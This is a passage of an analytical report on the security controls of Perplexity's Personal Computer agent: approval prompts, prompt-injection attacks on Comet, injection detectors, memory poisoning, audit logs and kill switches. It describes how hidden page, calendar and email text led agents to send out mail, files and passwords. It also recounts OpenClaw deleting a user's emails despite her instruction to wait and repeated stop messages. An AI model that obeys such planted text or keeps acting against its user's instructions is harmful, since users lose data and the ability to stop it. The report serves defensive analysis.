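| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The final step, from a log to a statement of the consequence, may also have helped, but the study was too small to be sure. Because half of the requests were unsafe, participants had good reason to be suspicious. Someone who sees one harmful request among thousands of harmless ones will probably be less alert.

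In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. Security warnings often increased participants' trust in the agent, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign of openness. The more effective warnings interrupted the task and were easy to check.

Many people eventually stop reviewing actions. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision, such as by showing a command but not the files it would affect.

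*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. Salerno and colleagues summarise the commercial choice as one between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions that users can barely see. Checking at sensible points during a task may be a better compromise. Salerno and colleagues report that participants in a 48-person study, *When Should Users Check?* (2025), preferred this to a single confirmation at the end.

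### A year of prompts

A simple calculation shows how small lapses add up. Suppose Personal Computer shows 40 prompts a day, one in 2,000 concerns a harmful action, and the user misses half of those. These are illustrative assumptions, since Perplexity has published no such figures. The number of harmful actions the user approves in a year is:

40 × 365 × 1/2,000 × 0.5 = 3.65, or about 3.7

The user answers 14,600 prompts, of which 7.3 are for harmful actions. Even this inattentive user prevents half of those actions, all of which would go ahead without approval. The table shows the results under other assumptions, with the total number of harmful actions held constant.

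| Design | Prompts per day | Harmful actions that go ahead per year |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 0 | 7.3 |
| The starting example | 40 | 3.7 |
| User misses 86.4%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 40 | 6.3 |
| Only harmless prompts removed, and the rest show consequences | 8 | 1.8 |
| Prompts removed at random, and the rest show consequences | 8 | 6.2 |

The last two rows use the 24.2% approval rate that Hossain and colleagues measured for their clearest design. In the better case, the software stops asking about 32 harmless actions a day, and the remaining eight prompts include every harmful action. The user then approves about half as many harmful actions as in the starting example. At the study's median times, the user would spend about four minutes a day on the eight prompts, compared with 11 minutes on 40 short ones.

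The random case is worse than the starting example because four-fifths of the harmful actions now run without a prompt. Asking less often helps only if the software can tell which actions are harmless. Perplexity does not define "sensitive," but what the word covers affects this result as much as the user's attention does. If the definition leaves out file deletion, even a careful user will never get the chance to stop a harmful deletion.

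### What approval is good for

Approval remains useful against obvious mistakes. A person can often see at once that an email has the wrong recipient or an order has the wrong quantity, if the prompt shows these details. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people using the clearest design refused 33 of 40 requests in which the problem was visible in the action itself. They did worse when the problem lay in earlier steps, refusing 58 of 80.

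The user also has information that the software lacks. In Yan's study, 27 of the 34 people asked to approve each action refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, but 30 allowed it to phone the airport to confirm a flight. Neither was part of the request. Whether an extra step is welcome depends on the person, and Perplexity would have to guess when writing a rule.

Automated checks have difficulty determining whether a user has consented to an action. In March, Anthropic tested its check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

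## Can a hostile message or web page misdirect the agent?

Researchers have repeatedly misdirected Comet, the browser that Personal Computer can operate, by placing instructions in web pages and in a calendar invitation. No comparable test of Personal Computer appears to be public. But those attacks exploit the way language models process text, so Personal Computer is probably vulnerable too.

### Why a model can mistake text for an instruction

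Ordinary software usually keeps commands apart from data, so a mail program can display a message that reads "delete everything" without deleting anything. But an agent built on a language model combines the developer's rules, the user's request and whatever it has just read into one long text before each step, and the model predicts what should come next. Labels can mark where each part came from, and training teaches models to favour the user's part, but they don't always do so. A stranger can write text that imitates a user's request or a system notice, and sometimes the model follows it.

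Developers have reduced the problem but not solved it. When OpenAI released its own agent, its security chief called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem", as quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security. In December 2025, OpenAI said that such flaws in browser agents were unlikely ever to be fully solved, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities*. Willison argues that a filter that stops 99% of attacks still fails as a security measure, because a determined attacker will keep trying until one gets through.

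When Personal Computer watches an inbox, anyone who knows the user's email address can send text to the model, even if the user never opens the message. A spam filter stops bulk mail but may let through a plausible message written for one person. *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* (Fadilpašić, October 2026) reported that researchers had found a way around the guardrails of Manus, another agent.

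OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) explains that the danger also grows with the apps and data an agent can use. An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent reads text from strangers, has access to private information and can send something out. *Perplexity Computer Agent Security Risks*, a profile by the security firm Adversa AI, finds all three conditions in Perplexity Computer's default configuration. Personal Computer adds the Mac's files and messages to the private information the agent can reach.

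### What researchers did to Comet

Perplexity hired the security consultancy Trail of Bits to test Comet before its release. In April 2025 the testers built five attacks, each of which sent the contents of the user's Gmail to a server the attacker controlled. The user only had to ask the assistant to summarise a web page the attacker had prepared. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026, quotes Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, as saying the audit helped the company find and close these gaps before launch. It does not describe a retest.

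Comet came out in July 2025, and the same month Brave, which makes a competing browser, found a closely related weakness in it. Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet passed page text to its model without separating it from the user's request. Again the user only asked for a summary, but a hidden comment on a Reddit page could make the assistant disclose the user's email address and a one-time login code, which was enough to take over their Perplexity account. Perplexity issued a fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that a later fix had worked. After publishing a week later, Brave discovered that Perplexity still had not fully blocked this kind of attack, and reported it again.

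In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave also reported, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, that Comet could follow nearly invisible text in a screenshot that the user had asked about. They give no date for a fix. This matters for Personal Computer because an agent that works through a Mac's screen may depend on images, and a filter that checks only text would miss instructions in them.

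Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes the attack closest to Personal Computer's situation. A calendar invitation looked normal at the top, but when the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the assistant searched the computer's files, opened one containing passwords and sent its contents to an outside server. Zenity (2026) disclosed a second attack that used the victim's signed-in session with the password manager 1Password to steal passwords or take over the account. Zenity sells security software for agents, so it benefits from alarming findings, but Perplexity reproduced the first attack and classified it as critical.

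Fixing the file attack took almost four months. Zenity reported it on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity produced a patch on 23 January 2026. Four days later Zenity found a way around the patch, and on 13 February it confirmed that a second patch worked. Perplexity also addressed the browser problem behind the 1Password attack before Zenity published its findings in March.

The final fix, which Zenity calls a hard boundary, prevents Comet's agent from opening any local files, whatever its model outputs. Perplexity also made the assistant stricter about asking for confirmation, which Zenity considers a softer protection. After running a browser agent for a year, Vardanyan (2025) similarly concluded in *Building Browser Agents* that filters make attacks less likely to succeed, but only limits in code rule out a whole class of them.

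Perplexity cannot copy Comet's block on opening local files to Personal Computer, because the product is meant to work with those files. Even if Comet still refuses to open a file, an instruction on a web page could in principle lead the Mac agent to open it with its own file tool. The folder limit would then have to protect local files in place of Comet's block, and it is not publicly known how Perplexity enforces that limit.

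New attacks continue to appear. In June 2026, *AI browsers like Perplexity Comet can be tricked into spilling your password* (Priyadarshini, 2026) described BioShocking, an exploit that presents the task to an AI browser as a game and then extracts private data.

### Perplexity's detector

Perplexity's main published defence is a detector that looks for prompt injections before the agent acts on a page. The first version, BrowseSafe, dates from 2025. The Decoder described a fast classifier that checks content in real time and passes uncertain cases to a larger model. Borderline examples go into later training.

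In October 2026, researchers at Perplexity, Purdue University and Rutgers University published a much larger study, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It collected 32,187 injections that Perplexity's browser agent had encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. This shows that people do plant such text, but it doesn't show how often the text worked.

The researchers started with about 1.15 million pages that an existing classifier or a search for suspicious phrases had flagged. They removed duplicates, then had three AI models each check every page twice for an instruction meant to draw an agent away from its task. They kept a page only if at least four of the six checks found one, and 5.3% of pages passed. An AI model then replaced names and other private details on each remaining page but left the injected instruction unchanged.

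Each attacked page is paired with a matching page without the injection, so a detector can't score well just by learning, for example, that attacks often appear on forums. The researchers also produced every page as HTML (the page's source code), Markdown (a simplified text version), an accessibility tree (an outline that screen readers use), and a screenshot. After running further checks and adding 6,488 injections from the earlier benchmark, they had 38,675 pairs, of which they set aside 9,175 for testing.

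They trained two small detectors on the rest, one for text and one for screenshots. They trained each one to classify pages correctly and to score the attacked page clearly higher than its twin.

A detector's F1 score combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are real, and a perfect score is 100. Depending on the format, the text detector scored between 92.98 and 98.29 and wrongly flagged 1.35% to 7.40% of clean pages. The best general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 91.5 and wrongly flagged roughly one clean page in seven. Perplexity's detector cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading commercial models.

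A separate detector is useful because a model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. The researchers tested 15 models both as detectors and as agents. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked only to look for attacks.

### How many alarms would be real?

Half of the test pages contained an attack. On the open web, attacks are much rarer, which changes what an alarm means. On HTML the detector classified 98.30% of pages correctly and wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean ones, so it passed 98.65% of clean pages. Because the two halves of the test were equal in size, overall accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of clean pages passed:

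98.30 = (share caught + 98.65) / 2

The share caught is therefore 97.95%, or about 98%.

Now suppose that one page in 1,000 is hostile and an agent reads 100,000 pages. The detector catches 98 of the 100 hostile pages. It also flags 1.35% of the 99,900 clean ones, which is about 1,349 false alarms:

98 / (98 + 1,349) = 0.068, or about 7%

The table repeats the calculation for the other formats. It also includes a stricter setting that the researchers tested, which raises fewer false alarms.

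| Format | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 98 | 1,349 | 6.8% |
| HTML, stricter setting | 97 | 829 | 10.5% |
| Markdown | 94 | 7,393 | 1.3% |
| Accessibility tree | 92 | 5,764 | 1.6% |
| Screenshot | 93 | 6,074 | 1.5% |

The rate of one hostile page in 1,000 is an assumption. At one in 100, about 42% of the HTML alarms would be real. But Perplexity's collection figures suggest that false alarms are common. Its existing classifier flagged about 603,000 pages, and the three models confirmed injections on 58,036 pages from the whole collection. Even if the classifier flagged all of those, only about one in ten of its alarms was real. The classifier may have been deliberately sensitive, since a larger model was available for uncertain cases.

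Although few of its alarms are real, the detector is still useful because it catches nearly all the attacks in the test. The harm done by false alarms depends on how the software responds to them. If it asked the user each time, the user would see about 14 false alarms for every real one on HTML and would probably stop reading them. In one of the paper's experiments, the software instead hid the flagged page and let the agent continue. That suits an agent working overnight better, but the agent sometimes loses a page it needs. With the detector on, the agent completed 91.21% of ordinary tasks, down from 97.85%.

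### Attacks that adapt

A 98% catch rate on known injections is weak evidence of protection against an attacker who can rewrite failed ones. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of attack using 1,024 tasks and seven AI models acting as agents, without the new detector. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. Another AI system then studied each failure and revised the text, with up to 64 attempts per task, and the average success rate rose to 78.79%.

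The models behind this average differed widely. Adapted attacks succeeded on 30.66% of tasks against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and on 95.41% against Kimi K2, an older Chinese model. Success also depended on the attacker's goal. When an attack had to change something, for example by taking an action in an app, the success rate against Sonnet 5 fell to 7.90%. The rate was 28.52% against GPT-5.5 and at least 59% against the other five models. Since Perplexity Computer divides work among many models, a user's risk may depend on which one reads a hostile email.

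Giving the attacker dozens of attempts is realistic because the attempts do not have to involve the victim. Zenity rehearsed its attack with two Google accounts of its own, refined the invitation until it worked reliably, and concluded that an attacker could then succeed against the real target with a single invitation. Anyone who pays for Perplexity Pro could rehearse against Personal Computer in the same way.

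Perplexity's researchers also tested their detector against adapted attacks, using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the agent. The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections. When the attacker could adapt, the detector lowered the attack success rate only from 93.55% to 84.18%. It helped more when the attacker had few attempts. After eight, the success rate was 60.35% with the detector and 78.91% without it. The detector therefore makes an attack take more time and resources, which may be enough to discourage someone who is sending the same text to thousands of people, but it offers much less protection to a person an attacker has singled out.

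The user may not notice when an attack gets through. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something despite the detector, the agent also finished the user's task.

### Does Personal Computer use the detector?

The October paper describes a browser agent and does not mention Personal Computer. The best evidence connecting the two is Adversa AI's profile, which covers both the cloud agent and its Mac extension. It cites Perplexity's May 2026 security documentation and reports that BrowseSafe scans outside content before the agent acts. This is presumably the earlier detector, as there is no public sign that the October version has replaced it. The profile is a secondary source and calls for some caution because it gives two different overall scores for the same product.

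The detector's results also may not apply to email. The benchmark contains 1,355 pairs of webmail pages, but the main results are broken down by page format rather than type of site. Mail that arrives through a Gmail connector or Apple Mail may not look like a web page. Adversa AI's phrase "external content" probably includes such mail, but nobody has published a detection rate for it.

Nothing public shows that Perplexity scans incoming iMessage texts for injections or has tested a detector on them. Text messages are short and have none of the page structure in the benchmark, so the published scores are a poor guide to how well the detector would work on them.

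### Messages that stay in memory

Many agents save notes between sessions, so a hostile message can plant a false note that causes harm weeks later. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tests this attack with emails and calendar invitations. In one example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The agent saves the claim, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

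The researchers ran 16 such scenarios on five memory systems, each paired with four language models. The agents saved the hostile content about 98% of the time, and on average it changed their later behaviour in about 60% of cases. A standard prompt injection, by comparison, almost always failed against three of the five systems.

Detectors had trouble with these messages because many of them gave no orders. One specialised detector caught none. A general model asked to look for injections caught 85% of the messages that gave direct commands but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. BrowseSafe++ may also miss messages that give no orders, such as an email saying that a supplier has changed its bank details. Its researchers looked for instructions that pull an agent away from its task, and they classified 96% of the injections in the benchmark as explicit.

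The tests used a simulated office and mostly small, inexpensive models. Torres and colleagues also built a defence that checks notes when the agent saves them and again when it retrieves them. The strictest version cut the average attack success rate to below 12% with three models and to 20% with the fourth. However, the simulated attackers did not know about the defence and could not adapt to it.

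In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw on a Mac mini connected to live Gmail, the payment service Stripe and local files. They tried 12 kinds of harm, including leaking private data and issuing refunds. The agent carried out the harmful action in 24.6% of cases on average in its normal state, and in 64% to 74% after the researchers corrupted its memory, rules or add-on skills.

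These rates exclude cases in which a user might have approved the harmful action, because Wang and colleagues counted any request for confirmation as a successful defence. A written rule telling the agent to confirm before acting did not help much. With that rule and similar ones in place, attacks on the most vulnerable model still succeeded about 60% of the time. Another defence, which told the agents to wait for the owner's approval before changing their memory or rules, cut successful corruption from 87% to 5% but also blocked more than nine in ten harmless updates.

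The percentages do not transfer to Personal Computer, which has different models and software. OpenClaw keeps its memory in files on the user's machine. Wang and colleagues corrupted that memory through direct prompts and add-ons, not incoming email. Torres and colleagues used email, but with simulated tools. Neither study followed an attack from a stranger's email to real harm in a finished product.

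The basic mechanism probably transfers to Personal Computer. Adversa AI reports that Perplexity Computer keeps memory across sessions, and it found no documented check on what goes into that memory. If Personal Computer saves facts from incoming mail, the contents of a hostile email could stay in the agent's memory after the user deletes the email.

### What the four controls would do

None of the four controls that Perplexity announced stops an injection from reaching the model. They can only affect what happens next.

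Folder selection can limit the damage to files, but it does not cover the mail and online accounts that the Trail of Bits and Brave attacks targeted.

Approval is the only one of the four that could prevent the harm altogether, provided that the software asks at the right moment and the user refuses. Adversa AI lists sending email, posting messages, making purchases and deleting as actions that Perplexity Computer asks the user to confirm, which is more specific than the press coverage of Personal Computer. The list omits opening a web page, an important gap because that is how the data left the computer in Zenity's attack. Comet opened the page without asking for confirmation. The table applies the two controls to attacks like those above.

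| Attack | Folder selection | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Copying Gmail to an outside website | No effect | Helps only if visiting a page can trigger a prompt |
| Copying files from the Mac to an outside website | Limits the loss to chosen folders | Helps only if reading a file or visiting a page can trigger a prompt |
| Posting a login code in a public reply | No effect | Probably triggers a prompt |
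| Emailing a document to a false address in memory | No effect | Probably triggers a prompt, but the user may not recognise the address as false |

The kill switch can limit a slow attack, such as mass deletion, if the user notices it, but it would be little use against a quick theft. Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser* reports that the file attack took less than a minute. In one version Comet displayed a warning only after the data had gone, and in another it displayed none.

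The audit trail only records what happened. It could help a user work out which message misdirected the agent and which files the agent opened, but only if it includes those details and the user knows to look. Zenity warns that many actions in such an attack would look legitimate in a log because the agent acts through the user's own accounts.

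## What does the audit trail record, and who can read it?

Individual Perplexity subscribers have a history of their conversations, and larger organisations can also receive audit logs. Perplexity's descriptions of both leave out the actions that set Personal Computer apart, such as opening a file on the Mac or reading a text in Messages. Customers therefore cannot tell from the documentation whether the agent records these actions.

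The launch promise of a full audit trail doesn't help much, because the coverage does not describe what a log entry contains.

### The history an individual sees

Perplexity calls a saved conversation a thread. According to Perplexity's *What is a Thread?*, a thread contains the user's first question, any follow-ups, all of the service's responses and their sources. Perplexity keeps threads indefinitely on a History page, which also includes scheduled tasks and conversations from Comet. Only the user can see a thread unless they share it.

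People using a search engine mostly want the answer, but people using an agent also need to know what it did between the request and the answer. A language model writes the agent's closing message, and its account of the work may be wrong. To check that account, users need the software that carries out the agent's actions to automatically record those actions and the files the agent opened.

Threads from Personal Computer may include such a list, but Perplexity's help page on threads doesn't mention the product. Perplexity's *What is Computer?* covers sub-agents, scheduled jobs and memory, but not an activity log. Adversa AI concluded that consumer and Pro subscribers get only a basic activity history, without a structured audit trail or alerts about unusual behaviour.

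Comet displays more detail, at least while it works. At the end of 2025, the AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.) recorded that Comet's sidebar showed the agent's actions and reasoning. Of the 30 agents in the Index, ten provided detailed traces of this kind, six showed only summarised reasoning, and 12 offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. A similar trace from the Mac, saved after each session, would give individual users much of what they need.

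Users can delete part of a thread, a whole thread or their entire history, and they cannot recover what they delete. They can export an answer as a PDF, Markdown or Word file, though Perplexity doesn't specify whether the export includes the agent's steps. According to Gomez, in *How long does Perplexity retain my search history*, closing an account removes the user's personal information from Perplexity's servers within 30 days. A user who wants to complain about the agent may therefore lose evidence by closing the account before saving it.

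Users can also show someone what happened by sharing a link to the thread, but anyone with the link can open it and pass it on. Adversa AI also lists a serious flaw, published in July 2025, that exposed session tokens through shared chat links. An exported file avoids both problems.

### The logs for organisations

Perplexity's *Audit Logs* describes a more formal record for Enterprise customers. An organisation qualifies if it has at least 50 seats or at least one user on the Enterprise Max plan. An administrator turns on the logs and gives Perplexity a web address, usually on the organisation's own server. Perplexity sends each entry there as the event occurs.

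Every entry has a unique identifier, the time, the type of event, and the user's email address. It also has the device's IP address and a line of text that identifies the browser or app. An optional session identifier links related entries, and an optional metadata field holds details that depend on the type of event.

Perplexity lists ten event types:

| Category | Events | Details that Perplexity documents |
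|---|---|---|
| User activity | Login, query, answer, file upload, file download | The query, the names of attached files, the full answer and the model that wrote it |
| Administration | Change of settings, adding members in bulk, removing members in bulk, internal action by Perplexity staff | The old and new values of a changed setting |
| Agent activity | Action by Comet's agent | None |

Perplexity defines the Comet event only as an automated action by the agent and gives no example entry, so a customer cannot tell whether the log would distinguish scrolling down a page from buying something on it. The log records changes to settings in much more detail, keeping the value before and after each change. If it did the same for edits to a spreadsheet, a customer could see exactly what the agent had changed.

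In September 2026, the list of audit events on Perplexity's help page included none for reading a local file, acting in a Mac app, using a connector, or approving or refusing an action. This conflicts with the page's introduction, where Perplexity promises "a record of every action" and coverage of "agent steps".

The list may be out of date. Perplexity evidently updated it to add Comet, but some of the sample entries are from 2024. Or steps on the Mac may appear inside another event, such as the metadata for an answer. An organisation can find out by giving Personal Computer a harmless task on a test Mac and checking the entries that arrive.

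Other companies document more. For Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, the company's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a single transcript for each session, with the prompts, responses and content of tool calls. Anthropic says a separate export includes the paths of connected folders. Cribl's *Stop guessing what your AI did* reports that this export also shows which files Cowork read or changed, and whether each action was approved by a person or automatically by the software. Cribl sells tools for handling such data, so it has a reason to praise the export, but its description is specific enough for a customer to check.

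These records are also for organisations, and Anthropic's export sends nothing until an administrator sets it up. Still, the records show that a desktop agent can log its use of local files.

### A message, a file and an email

Suppose an employee asks Personal Computer to answer a supplier's question about an invoice. The agent reads the supplier's text in Messages, opens the invoice in a selected folder and emails a copy through a Gmail connector. The table compares a useful record of this task with the entries it would generate under Perplexity's published event types.

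| Step | A useful record | Perplexity's published events |
|---|---|---|
| The employee makes the request | The wording, time, person and device | A query event with all of these, although the device appears only as an IP address and a browser or app |
| The agent reads the message | The app, the sender and every conversation the agent opened | No matching event |
| The agent opens the invoice | The file's full path, a fingerprint of its contents, and whether the agent changed it | No matching event, unless the software treats the file as an attachment or upload |
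| The agent sends the email | The account, recipient, subject and attachment, plus who approved it and what the prompt showed | No matching event |
| The agent reports back | The full reply and the model that wrote it | An answer event with both |

The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing the file changes the code, so the organisation can later prove which version the agent opened, without having to keep a copy of the file in the log.

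If the agent used Gmail's website in Comet instead of the connector, the log should also contain a Comet event for the email. The event's metadata might include the recipient, but Perplexity doesn't document this.

If the agent attached a confidential price list that was next to the invoice, the published events would show the organisation the employee's request and the agent's reply, which might be "I've sent the invoice". The organisation could not tell from these events whether the agent confused two file names or followed a hidden instruction in the supplier's text.

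In this case, the organisation could fill some gaps from other sources. Gmail's Sent folder would show the recipient and the attachment, and the supplier's text would probably still be in Messages. But if the agent also read 40 unrelated conversations while looking for the supplier's question, there might be no other record of that. What the agent reads is therefore the most important thing for Perplexity to add to the log, especially since the agent may not ask for approval before it reads.

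### What a log is good for

A good log lets people reconstruct a mistake and can support a complaint. The log matters because other companies' records often show the agent's actions as the user's own. The AI Agent Index cites reports that Comet's web requests appear to come from the user's home connection and that Comet identifies itself the same way Chrome does. If the agent orders the wrong laptop, the shop's records may show only that the customer logged in and bought it.

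This problem could be more serious for an employee. United Nations University warned that auditors would attribute Comet's actions to the human user. If the agent copies a client list to the wrong place, the employee may need Perplexity's record to show that they didn't do it themselves. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes a simple remedy, in which each entry marks the actor as an AI agent, names the person who started the work, and identifies the agent's session if there is one. In Perplexity's list, only the Comet event identifies an agent as the actor.

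Logs can also show patterns that aren't visible in a single entry. An agent's job may involve opening one payroll file, but probably not 300 overnight. Adversa AI advises organisations to set automatic alerts for unusual connector use and to record whole sessions when a task involves sensitive connectors. Because Perplexity sends log entries immediately, an organisation's software could raise an alarm within seconds, but only about events that the log includes.

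Individual subscribers have a much cruder signal in their credit balance and usage, which they can check online. Computer tasks use credits, so an unexplained drop in the balance could mean that the agent ran a task the user didn't expect, but it would not show what the agent did.

Some investigations need records that go back months. If a hostile email plants a false address in the agent's memory in March and the agent uses it in August, an investigator needs the entries from both months. Perplexity's indefinite storage helps individuals with this, and an organisation can keep its own logs as long as it likes. But the published list of events doesn't include saving something to memory, so the March entry might not exist.

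Even a complete log cannot prevent the first harmful action, and it helps afterwards only if somebody reads it. People use Personal Computer to avoid supervising routine work, so few will read a long list of steps every evening. They would be more likely to read a short daily list of sent messages, deleted files and purchases, but Perplexity has not announced one.

### Who holds the record, and can anyone change it?

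Perplexity holds an individual user's history, but it says the user can edit their original question, have another model rewrite the answer, or remove part of a thread. These features are convenient for research, but they make a thread weaker evidence because a bank or employer cannot be sure it is complete. Perplexity may keep the earlier versions, but its help page doesn't mention this.

The agent might also be able to delete its own history. Using a browser where the user is signed in to Perplexity, it could in principle open the History page and delete a thread. Perplexity asks for confirmation before a deletion, but the agent may be able to confirm it too. There is no public report of this happening. A log that neither the user nor the agent could edit would prevent it.

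An organisation's log is harder to tamper with because each entry goes to a separate server. Neither employees nor Perplexity can normally change the entries there, but the people who run the server can. This matters if the organisation and an employee disagree about who caused a leak. The people who run the server can also read the full text of employees' questions, so the log needs protection.

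Someone outside the organisation might be able to add false entries. Perplexity can include a secret token with each delivery so that the receiving server can check that the entry is genuine, but it does not describe a digital signature for individual entries. Anyone who stole the token and knew the server's address could imitate Perplexity. The company advises customers to keep the token and address confidential and to replace the token periodically.

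Entries can also go missing without any tampering. If the organisation's server is down, Perplexity records the failed delivery in its own system, but it does not describe a way to download the missing entries later. Organisations that send their logs to a Slack channel also lose detail, because Perplexity cuts each metadata value to 500 characters. That could remove most of a long answer, so Slack is better for receiving alerts than for keeping the only copy of the log.

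Perplexity's audit logs are off until an administrator enables them, so an organisation that does this only after an incident may have no entries from the day it needs to investigate. Microsoft says that detailed logs of computer use are on by default in Copilot Studio, its tool for building business agents, although an administrator can switch them off.

Which part of the system writes the log also matters. GitLab's *Audit AI events* describes records that come from a gateway, a server that the company's agent sessions pass through, so the agent does not have to report its own actions. Perplexity could do something similar for work that passes through its cloud, but that is harder when the work stays on the Mac. With Hybrid Compute, one task could leave records both in the cloud and on the Mac.

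Coverage of local mode does not explain where the session record is stored. If it stays on the Mac, an agent with broad access to files might be able to change it. If Perplexity copies it to the cloud, the record could include private information that the user chose local mode to protect. Perplexity could upload only the names and fingerprints of files, but a name such as "divorce settlement draft" would still reveal private information.

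## What can the kill switch stop, and what can be undone?

The kill switch is the only one of Perplexity's four controls designed to end a task already under way. Reporters have added little to the company's March promise of "immediate control". Cult of Mac took that to mean the switch can shut the system down at once, and MacRumors listed a kill switch in April without describing it. No report shows the switch or makes clear whether it is in the Mac app, the iPhone app or both.

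The kill switch may well work from a phone. Neowin called it a remote switch, and Hall's article, *Perplexity’s Personal Computer is a cloud-based AI agent running on Mac mini*, quotes the March announcement's promise of an agent "controllable from any device, anywhere". MacRumors reported that users can manage tasks from an iPhone, but that could mean only sending the agent a new instruction. Cult of Mac's example of remote control was redirecting the agent to a new priority, which works only if the AI model reads the message and follows it. People need a kill switch for when the model doesn't follow instructions.

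The coverage is even less clear about which parts of a task the kill switch stops. One task can involve the Mac app, sub-agents on Perplexity's servers, connectors to services such as Gmail, and jobs scheduled for later. The phrase "immediate control" could describe a button that freezes only the Mac app or one that cancels everything.

### The OpenClaw email deletion

OpenClaw's deletion of Meta director Summer Yue's emails in February 2026 shows why these details matter. She was running the agent on a Mac mini, and it had worked well on a small test inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was archiving old mail from some of her accounts when she asked it to check another inbox too. This was her real inbox, which was far larger than the test one. She told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing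 until she approved.

A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, which includes the conversation and everything the agent has read. When the contents of Yue's inbox filled the window, OpenClaw replaced older text with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. By Yue's account, which Willison reproduces, the summary left out her instruction to wait, but the agent still had the task of clearing out old mail.

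Yue's screenshots show that at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile, the agent kept issuing commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of mail to keep. In a post that Krebs on Security (2026) also quoted, Yue wrote that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) reproduces a later message in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

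Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports the loss of hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete emails". The commands in the screenshots moved mail to the trash, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue may have recovered most of them, but the coverage doesn't establish whether she did.

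Compaction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why Yue's messages failed to stop it. Readers quoted by Tom's Hardware suggested a likely reason, which is that OpenClaw's built-in stop command responded only to a plain "stop". The software presumably passed anything longer to the model as ordinary conversation. Release notes for a test version numbered for the next day, 24 February, support this explanation (OpenClaw, 2026). The developers added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which Yue had sent, to the phrases that halt the agent, along with stop words in other languages. The notes do not mention her, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

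The new version still recognized a stop phrase only when it was the whole message, so Yue's 6:02 message, "Stop don't do anything", would probably still have gone to the model. A frightened user shouldn't have to guess the right wording, which is a good argument for a button.

With a working kill switch on her phone, Yue could have stopped the agent at about 6:00, when she was asking what it was doing, and saved the emails it deleted over the next few minutes. The switch would not have preserved her instruction, prevented the first deletions or restored deleted emails. To prevent the first deletions, the software would have had to require her approval before deleting anything, whether or not the model retained her instruction.

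### Stopping an agent that runs in two places

Killing the processes on the Mac mini worked because OpenClaw ran there. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies often host an agent's model remotely, while the software that connects the model to files and tools runs on the user's machine. The model produces only text, so once the local software stops, nothing turns that text into actions.

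Personal Computer also acts from Perplexity's cloud, which runs heavier tasks, according to the launch text in MacTech. It reaches Gmail through connectors. If it were emptying a mailbox through a connector, killing every process on the Mac might not stop it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to save old email attachments to the Mac and delete the emails. One sub-agent works on Gmail through a connector, and another works on the Mac's folders. The user sees that important messages are disappearing and presses stop. To end the task completely, the software has to do five things:

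1. Block new actions in both places. If the Mac has lost its connection, a stop signal from the user's phone may not reach it.
2. Account for commands already sent. A single request to Gmail can cover hundreds of messages, and Perplexity cannot take it back once Google has accepted it.
3. Stop every sub-agent. If only the coordinating model stops, a sub-agent may still finish the work it has.
4. Clear whatever is waiting. A scheduled job, a trigger or an automatic retry could start the deletions again.
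5. Cut off access. A connector uses a token, a digital key that Google issues when the user authorises the link. Stopping the task does not cancel the token, so any job that survives can go on using it.

AppleInsider described Personal Computer as hosting ongoing processes that can resume without being relaunched. Resuming this way is useful after a power cut, but after an emergency stop it could restart the task the user wanted to end. A kill switch therefore needs to keep the agent off until the user turns it back on.

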